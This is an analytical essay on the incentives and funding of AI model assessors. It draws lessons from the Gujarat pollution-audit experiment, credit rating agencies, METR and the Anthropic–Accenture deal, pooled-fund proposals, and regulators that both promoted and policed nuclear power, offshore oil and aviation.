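In an invented example, a client pays a testing laboratory $1 million a year and would normally stay for another five years. If the laboratory fails the client's model, there is a 60 percent chance that the client will leave, so an honest report costs the laboratory an expected $3 million in future fees. A false pass would cost it $20 million in fines and lost reputation if discovered, but the chance of discovery is only 10 percent. The expected penalty is therefore $2 million, less than the expected loss of fees, so the laboratory passes the faulty model. It would report the fault if the chance of discovery rose above 15 percent or the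 penalty rose above $30 million.

If a public body instead chooses the laboratory, pays it a fixed fee and gives it future work whatever its verdict, the laboratory loses no money by reporting honestly. Even a 1 percent chance of being caught concealing a fault, with an expected penalty of $200,000, is then enough to make it report the fault.

But the laboratory might not look for faults at all. If a thorough test costs $300,000, skipping it and reporting a pass saves more than the $200,000 at risk. Someone therefore still has to check the laboratory's work, even though independent payment removes the reason to be lenient.

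Letting developers choose their assessors and control the fee makes the problems with auditee-pays worse. An assessor known for strictness may lose other clients as well as the one it failed, and a developer can set the fee below the cost of a proper test.

Most assessors care about the truth, so passing a system that should fail is worse for them than it is in the model. But honest assessors will tend to lose clients to lenient ones, so the market can become more lenient overall even if no assessor changes its behavior.

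### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of this reasoning comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

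Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
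- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

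Near the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors also put 73 percent of the plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range.

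Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. Their staff and equipment were the same, so the difference came from the incentives. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

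About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

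The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over. Accurate reports changed what plants did when a bad result had serious consequences, which is a reason for caution about AI assessors whose findings lead only to advice.

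### What the experiment can and cannot isolate

The experiment shows the effect of the whole package. Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks from the start, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. The bonus may have made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise. Audit firms also seem to have reported more accurately on plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, presumably because they realized that someone might check those plants too.

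Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to bring auditors work.

Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to AI. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy or how hard they would lobby to reduce it. The study lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Most importantly, a second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same equipment, but there is no equally settled way to check whether an assessor searched hard enough for a hidden ability in an AI model.

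Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need a long time to get to know a client. This surely applies to frontier AI companies.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and whoever issues the debt usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to certify the bundles as AAA, the safest grade. The policy analyst Keller Scholl describes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* how a bank could go to a more compliant agency if someone at the first doubted that a bundle deserved the grade. The ratings stopped matching the risks, even though the government had certified the agencies.

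Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the rating agencies' mistakes were not just bad luck. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The difference was larger when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the model of the laboratory would predict.

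Scholl cites this history in opposing proposals for a market in AI auditors. Under these proposals, the government would license several private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI systems against set criteria, and developers would choose among them. He argues that IVOs would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price.

He also explains why penalties did not restrain the rating agencies. Punishment would come about a decade later and would not threaten the firm's survival, but an agency that stayed out of the boom would lose market share immediately. Accounting has a similar problem. The accountants for FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms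 because so few are left. A regulator with few qualified AI assessors would probably be just as reluctant to disqualify one.

Some customers avoid products that were laxly inspected. A person buying a building, for example, wants strict fire codes because the building might otherwise burn down. But Scholl expects some AI buyers to prefer a lightly checked product, since much of the potential harm would fall on other people.

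People discussed random assignment as part of the solution for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs better at measuring safety. This is a serious problem for any plan in which developers are the customers. It is less serious if assessors compete for work from a public body that rewards thorough testing, although that body would have to be able to recognize thorough testing.

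### How AI evaluators pay their bills

The nonprofit METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy on employees was less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and employees' gifts stayed below half of METR's funding.

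Donations can support a large evaluator. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

METR still depends on developers in other ways. It uses many free tokens from them, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes earlier gifts of credits for computing power. An evaluator that had to buy its tokens would be a customer of the companies it assessed, which is not obviously better. METR's reliance on developers for access is the greater concern. In terms of the model, the risk of losing access can deter an honest report just as the risk of losing fees can.

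METR has nonetheless published unwelcome findings. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed its next risk report that autumn. This is only one case, but it suggests that the threat of losing access has not stopped METR from publishing criticism.

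Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors who give because they fear AI could also influence an evaluator in the other direction. They may prefer alarming results, and an evaluator that depends on their money has a reason to produce them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR might take part using its own funds. The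 Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can assess other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

Anthropic therefore chose its assessor, agreed the funding with it and can presumably decide whether to continue. Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy, since Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture as part of a partnership to help Accenture's clients adopt AI.

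On the day of the evaluation announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, should have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and should not have their pay depend on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. But a large consulting firm can survive losing one client more easily than a small laboratory can, and it has a wider reputation to protect.

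Accenture is a for-profit company. Brundage and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that private evaluators were typically nonprofits, and estimated that these nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Commercial firms could expand that capacity quickly. A for-profit assessor has owners who expect a return, but a nonprofit that depends on one developer's annual contract has almost as much to lose from failing that developer's model.

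### A pooled fund

The most detailed plan for taking all three powers away from AI companies is a pooled fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a law that would make companies pay for assessment in advance. Each company's fee would depend on how many models it has, how much they change and how hard they are to assess.

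One body would decide which assessors qualify. A separately governed fund administrator within it would collect the fees, assign assessors and pay them. Neither companies nor assessors could help govern the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

1. Core verification pays for the assessments themselves.
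2. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original assessor can veto this work.
3. An account for shared methods and new entrants gives grants for training, proficiency tests and reusable tools.
4. Public reporting pays for collecting and publishing findings from many assessments.
5. Administration and oversight covers security, appeals, financial audits and reviews of performance.

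Assessors would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would first reject plans that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare prices among the rest. It would also consider each assessor's results in past quality reviews. The company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. This largely answers Scholl's objection, because assessors would still compete, but for the committee's approval.

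The fund would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. Such a bonus requires a correct answer to compare with, which many AI tests lack. The repeat tests funded by the protected reserve are the closest equivalent to back-checks. If administrators let the reserve run out, assessors would have secure incomes and little reason to work hard.

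A fund also concentrates power in its administrator. Assessors will need to please the administrator instead of developers, and the administrator could favor familiar firms or popular methods. The plan includes fixed terms and recusal rules to limit that power, but it has no complete defense against a government that dislikes the findings and approves a tiny budget. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation business, which could benefit from such a fund.

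Voluntary funding pools are weaker still. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million to cover six years. Meta cannot take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to add more.

A regulator can also separate payment from choice without a pool. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority may appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. In other cases, the firm also appoints the expert, so it could look for a lenient one.

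Brundage and colleagues say that even a small levy could support many more assessors, but they recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence about the alternatives.

### Audit oversight and drug-review fees

Kalkar and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as one of their models. The US Congress created this nonprofit body in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may perform audits, reviews parts of the auditors' work, conducts investigations and sets fines. Public companies and securities brokers must pay a fee to support it.

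But the fee pays for the PCAOB, and companies still choose their own auditors, negotiate the price and decide whether to keep them. The PCAOB's inspections and fines instead raise the expected penalty for a false pass. In the invented example, this would mean raising the chance of exposure from 10 percent to more than 15 percent while the $3 million in future fees remained at stake. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, which would have limited their power over repeat business, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

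Drug-review fees leave companies with less power over their assessor. Under a 1992 law, American drug makers pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. A company cannot take its drug to a more lenient agency or withhold the fee because it dislikes a reviewer's questions.

Such fees could push an agency to decide too quickly. Companies lose sales while they wait for a decision, so they have reason to ask for firm deadlines in return for supporting the fee. An agency that depends on the money may then hesitate to spend another three months on an ambiguous result. Faster review can also help patients, so speed is harmful only when it makes the review less thorough. The danger would be greater in AI, where leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. Even if a fund kept its assessors independent of every company, it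 could still give them too little time.

The fees also pay only for the review. Drug makers still pay for their own trials and decide how to run them, so the fees do not remove the sponsorship bias found in drug studies. An AI fund that paid only for reviews of companies' own test results would have the same limitation.

### Limits on shares and advice

Conflict-of-interest rules for assessors are easier to introduce than a new fund. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from assessing a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. They would also bar assessors from selling advice to the companies they assess or helping those companies fix problems found in the assessment. American law already bars financial auditors from selling some non-audit services to the companies they audit.

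These limits can greatly reduce what an assessor stands to lose by failing a model. If the laboratory in the example also sold the developer $4 million a year of consulting, failing the model would put $25 million at risk over five years instead of $5 million. At the same 60 percent chance of losing the client, the expected loss would rise from $3 million to $15 million. A ban on consulting would bring it back to $3 million, but that is still more than the expected penalty for a false pass, and the developer would keep all three powers over the assessment itself.

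Requiring payment in advance, as New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to in 2008, has a similarly limited effect. The assessor keeps its current fee if the client dislikes the verdict, but it can still lose the client's future business.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who sets the fee | Who decides on repeat work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
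| Auditee-pays | Company | Company and assessor | Company | The company can use all three powers |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Presumably Anthropic | Accenture has other business to protect |
| Donations, as at METR | Company, by granting access | No fee; donors set the budget | Company, by renewing access | Loss of access; donors' preferences |
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | Researchers | Researchers, at random | Collusion with back-checkers |
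| Pooled fund | Administrator's committee | Administrator, after bids | Administrator's committee | Favoritism or a starved budget |
| PCAOB | Company | Company and auditor | Company | Penalties may be too small |
| Drug-review fees | The law names one agency | The law | No rival agency exists | Pressure for speed; companies run the trials |
| Limits on shares and advice | Company | Company and assessor | Company | The assessment fee is still at stake |

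A fund would achieve little if a company could refuse to cooperate with its assigned assessor. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a neutral authority settle disputes over access. They would also let assessors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding evidence.

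## Regulators that also promoted their industry: nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation

An assessor that takes no money from companies may still want the industry to succeed if promoting it is part of the assessor's job. In nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation, the United States and Japan gave single agencies the job of both promoting and regulating the industry, then separated the two roles in most cases after accidents. Since 2025 the US government has partly reversed two of these separations. Some public bodies that test or regulate AI, such as the US Commerce Department's AI testing center and the EU's AI Office, have a milder form of this dual mandate.

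### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes an agency under pressure to show results because utilities were hesitant to invest, Britain and the Soviet Union seemed to be pulling ahead, and a congressional committee kept threatening to make the AEC build plants itself.

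In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a complex and little-tested design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

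The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the panel, because the company had agreed to run tests that would answer the panel's questions. In August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily grant a permit before being satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important program. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the panel's report.

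Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the agency that succeeded the AEC, think the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, but not more important. Officials could see progress in a reactor under construction, while safety questions were matters of judgment that they could assume someone would resolve later. The theory of clashing tasks predicts this pattern. But the AEC's regulatory staff imposed many requirements against the industry's wishes.

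After the Detroit dispute, congressional staff advised against splitting the AEC, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress instead gave the expert panel a permanent legal basis in 1957, made its licensing reports public and required a hearing on every reactor.

These reforms did not save the AEC's reputation. In 1971, after tests raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown, the agency issued interim requirements before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Public hearings lasted 135 days and revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would act as a referee, but critics continued to attack the dual mandate.

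Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, partly in response to the energy crisis. President Nixon had asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress found that separating licensing and regulation from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The AEC's other functions became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

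### A separate regulator with the old habits

The NRC took over licensing and rule-making from the AEC's regulatory staff. In March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though very little radiation escaped. One NRC commissioner told the President's commission on the accident that the agency was still basically geared to nurturing a growing industry.

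The commission largely agreed, finding in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, part of its 1979 report, that an "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Applicants had to analyze only accidents that began with a single failure. If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. Inspectors often relied on the companies' own records without checking independently. The commission wanted a new administrator from outside the NRC who would bring in new people.

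After the accident, the NRC tightened the training and licensing of operators and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site. These changes came more than four years after the separation, so the accident is a more likely cause than the change of mandate.

### Giving the NRC a second aim again

Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in nuclear power had too little reason to approve it. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He blamed the NRC's caution for the fact that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Walker and Wellock note that utilities had stopped ordering plants by the end of 1978. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC gave full-power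 licenses to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

The order makes facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission, alongside ensuring safety. It cites a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees the agency can recover. The order also requires staff cuts.

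The NRC does not own or fund reactors, so this is far from a return to the AEC. But it now has an aim that competes with thorough review and is easier to measure, since anyone can see whether it met a deadline. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy while saying that rising demand for power required regulators to license reactors faster.

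The NRC has begun carrying out the order. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a November rule that sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings. Another rule narrows the work of the expert panel that objected to the Detroit reactor. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the panel would focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and lose its power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17. A design as new as Detroit's would still go to the panel, whose current chairman supports the change.

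The NRC's boundary with the Department of Energy may matter more. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the department authorizes reactors for research (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The department now runs a program to get private test reactors built quickly, and it rewrote its safety standards to make approval easier. Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reports that two companies had switched on reactors by late June 2026.

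Under the order, if the department has tested a design and found it safe, the NRC is to consider only risks that arise from the new commercial use, so the promoter's judgment would replace part of the regulator's. The rule the NRC completed in October is more cautious. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* explains that companies may reuse test results from the energy and defense departments, but the NRC says it will still review every application independently. It will have fewer experienced people for these reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC was losing its most senior staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

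### Offshore oil and the Minerals Management Service

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from drilling and enforced safety rules on the rigs. A safety order that delayed a well could therefore delay revenue the agency was supposed to collect.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Over the next year and a half, the Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service in three. One office took over revenue collection, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took inspections and enforcement. The split was meant to stop one agency from both promoting and policing offshore development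 (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate to avoid future conflicts of interest. But it treats the conflict between leasing and safety as "perceived", on the grounds that reviews attributed the disaster mainly to the companies rather than to the old agency's structure.

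This is only partly right. The national commission that investigated the spill for President Obama blamed the companies' management, but it also called the root causes systemic and said a similar disaster might well recur without reform of both industry practice and government policy. It recommended an independent safety agency within the department.

The department's practical case for a single agency is better. The two bureaus had separate executives and computer systems, although they shared locations and their work overlapped. They oversaw nearly 2,000 leases and 1,300 structures and carried out about 12,000 inspections a year. A single agency could consider safety from the first lease to the removal of the rig and move specialists where they were needed.

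But the same director will now be responsible for both leasing and inspections while leasing is growing. Schuler notes that a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades, and the order describes the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda. The director has nine months to settle the new structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. This could preserve some separation, but only between teams that report to the same director.

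*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the regulators after the 2010 disaster have warned that recombining them could weaken oversight. *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation* (EIN Presswire) quotes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to investigate. The lawmakers were also worried about staffing, and *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that both bureaus had lost scores of employees before the merger.

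### Japan and the international separation rule

Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires countries to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the functions of the nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not require a separate ministry. Countries report on their own arrangements and question one another at regular review meetings, but no court enforces the article.

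Japan joined the convention before it took effect, but from 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional posts. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission under the Cabinet Office gave a second opinion. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged the regulator effectively independent, but suggested making that independence clearer in law.

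On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut all power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not make the company act. The commission called the relationship regulatory capture and noted that TEPCO knew far more about its plants than the officials overseeing them did.

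The Nuclear Safety Commission had also failed. It was formally separate from the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, but it still depended on the industry for its reasoning. In the early 1990s, it decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked the operators to write the justification.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority introduced stricter standards in 2013 and applied them to existing plants, and the first reactor restarted under them in 2015. In November 2024 it formally refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The refusal suggests the authority is willing to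 impose large costs on an operator, but it doesn't show how much of this willingness comes from independence and how much from stricter standards or the memory of Fukushima.

### Aviation after the promotional duty

From its creation in 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too easy on the fast-growing airline. That October, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's mandate and made safety and security its highest priorities.

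The change was smaller than it sounds, because the law still required the FAA to encourage and develop civil aviation. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not mean to change the agency's organization or functions.

The new mandate also left in place the FAA's decades-old system of delegating some of its certification work to private engineers. The agency relied on them because it could not hire enough specialists and manufacturers knew their own aircraft best. A 2005 rule allowed companies to run whole units to do this work. The engineers in Boeing's unit acted on the FAA's behalf but remained on Boeing's payroll, so their work was a form of self-assessment.

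In 2017 the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Faulty readings triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of respondents with this authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

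Even if the FAA had had no wish to promote Boeing, it would still have depended on those engineers to tell it about the simulator test. The crashes show that a safety mandate gives little protection when the regulator's information comes from people whom the manufacturer can promote or dismiss. The FAA had also certified many safe aircraft using delegation, so the crashes are not evidence that all delegation is dangerous.

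A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over who serves in these units and barred companies from interfering with them, but still let the FAA delegate work to them. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some planes, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

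### Why reforms after disasters are weak evidence

| Separation | What else changed |
|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1975 | Little at first; major new rules followed the 1979 accident |
| US offshore oil, 2010–2011 | Tougher standards for wells and blowout preventers, more inspection capacity |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Stricter standards for existing plants, long shutdowns |
| US aviation, 1996 | Closer scrutiny of airlines after the ValuJet crash; delegation continued |

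A government rarely makes only one reform after a disaster. It also spends more money and writes new rules, and companies are more careful for a time because they have seen the damage an accident can do. The Interior Department now argues that the rules adopted after Deepwater Horizon make the separate bureaus unnecessary. It could be right, but this can't be confirmed from the years since 2010, because the rules and the separate bureaus were in place together.

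Disasters are also too rare for counting them to show much about whether reforms worked. If a spill as large as Deepwater Horizon happened once every 30 years on average, there would be a nearly 60 percent chance of not having another in the 16 years after the 2010 reforms, even if the reforms had achieved nothing. The absence of another spill that large is therefore weak evidence that they worked.

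The choice of cases adds a further bias, because people study these agencies after something goes wrong and rarely investigate dual mandates that caused no trouble. A better test would compare many regulators, with and without promotional duties, on common events such as refused applications and penalties.

The changes at the NRC in 1975 and the FAA in 1996 come closest to isolating the effect of a new mandate, because much of each agency's work continued as before. Investigators later found serious failures at both, which suggests that the change was not enough, though either agency might have done worse without it. Records of individual decisions are more informative about how the duty to promote an industry affected safety in the first place. In 1956, Vance said openly that the AEC was relaxing its usual practice to avoid delaying a program it wanted. His remark is good evidence that such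 a duty can compromise a safety decision, but it does not show how a separate regulator would have voted.

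## Governments that regulate, fund and own frontier AI

A government may want an industry to succeed even without a duty to promote it, like the one the Atomic Energy Commission had. Governments subsidize AI companies and their suppliers, own shares in some of them and buy their products.

Suppose a government tester finds an ambiguous sign that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and asks for two more months. An official whose job is to promote AI will see the delay as a setback, because the official's superiors want to hear about growth. If the government has subsidized the developer's data centers, a delay leaves expensive machines idle and prompts questions about why ministers backed the company. If the government owns shares in the developer, it loses money as soon as the share price falls.

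A buyer's reaction is harder to predict. A defense ministry that wants a model may press for quick approval or may prefer to keep the model off the market so that only its own staff can use it. It may also treat a supplier harshly after a dispute over contract terms.

Governments already have a financial interest in companies' success because they tax corporate profits. The US federal rate is 21 percent, which is a little like owning a fifth of each company without a vote. But the tax applies to all companies alike and goes into general revenue, so officials are unlikely to approve a model just to raise tax revenue. A shareholding, by contrast, is a stake in one company, and anyone can look up its price.

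### The Commerce Department and its testing center

The US Commerce Department has several of these interests at once. Its mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the department because this mission could conflict with safety testing. The department also subsidizes chipmakers, made the government's investment in Intel and enforces export controls on AI chips.

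When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he promised that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports that the center's tasks also included helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The body that tests American models for serious flaws is therefore also supposed to help American technology succeed abroad.

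The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent director and the head of NIST was filling in. According to Transformer, a $10 million government loan spread over two years raised the center's 2026 budget from its regular $10 million to about $15 million.

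The center had also stopped publishing its assessments of models. In June, White House officials told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted more say over testing. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

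The halt in publication probably does more harm than the vacancy. CAISSI cannot order a company to do anything, so a public report is one of its few ways to pressure a company that ignores its advice. Some findings should stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. But when the center publishes nothing, the public cannot tell whether it found no problems or officials chose not to disclose them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

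The informal reporting to the White House may become more formal. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center.

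The events of June lend some support to the hope that closeness to the president will bring the center influence as well as money. The center apparently tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government restricted the model, yet Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. Independent assessments are of little use if nobody consults them. However, a center could brief the White House every day and still publish its results on a schedule that no official can change. By November 2026, CAISSI had moved closer to the president without any such protection.

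### Voluntary review and the restrictions on Anthropic

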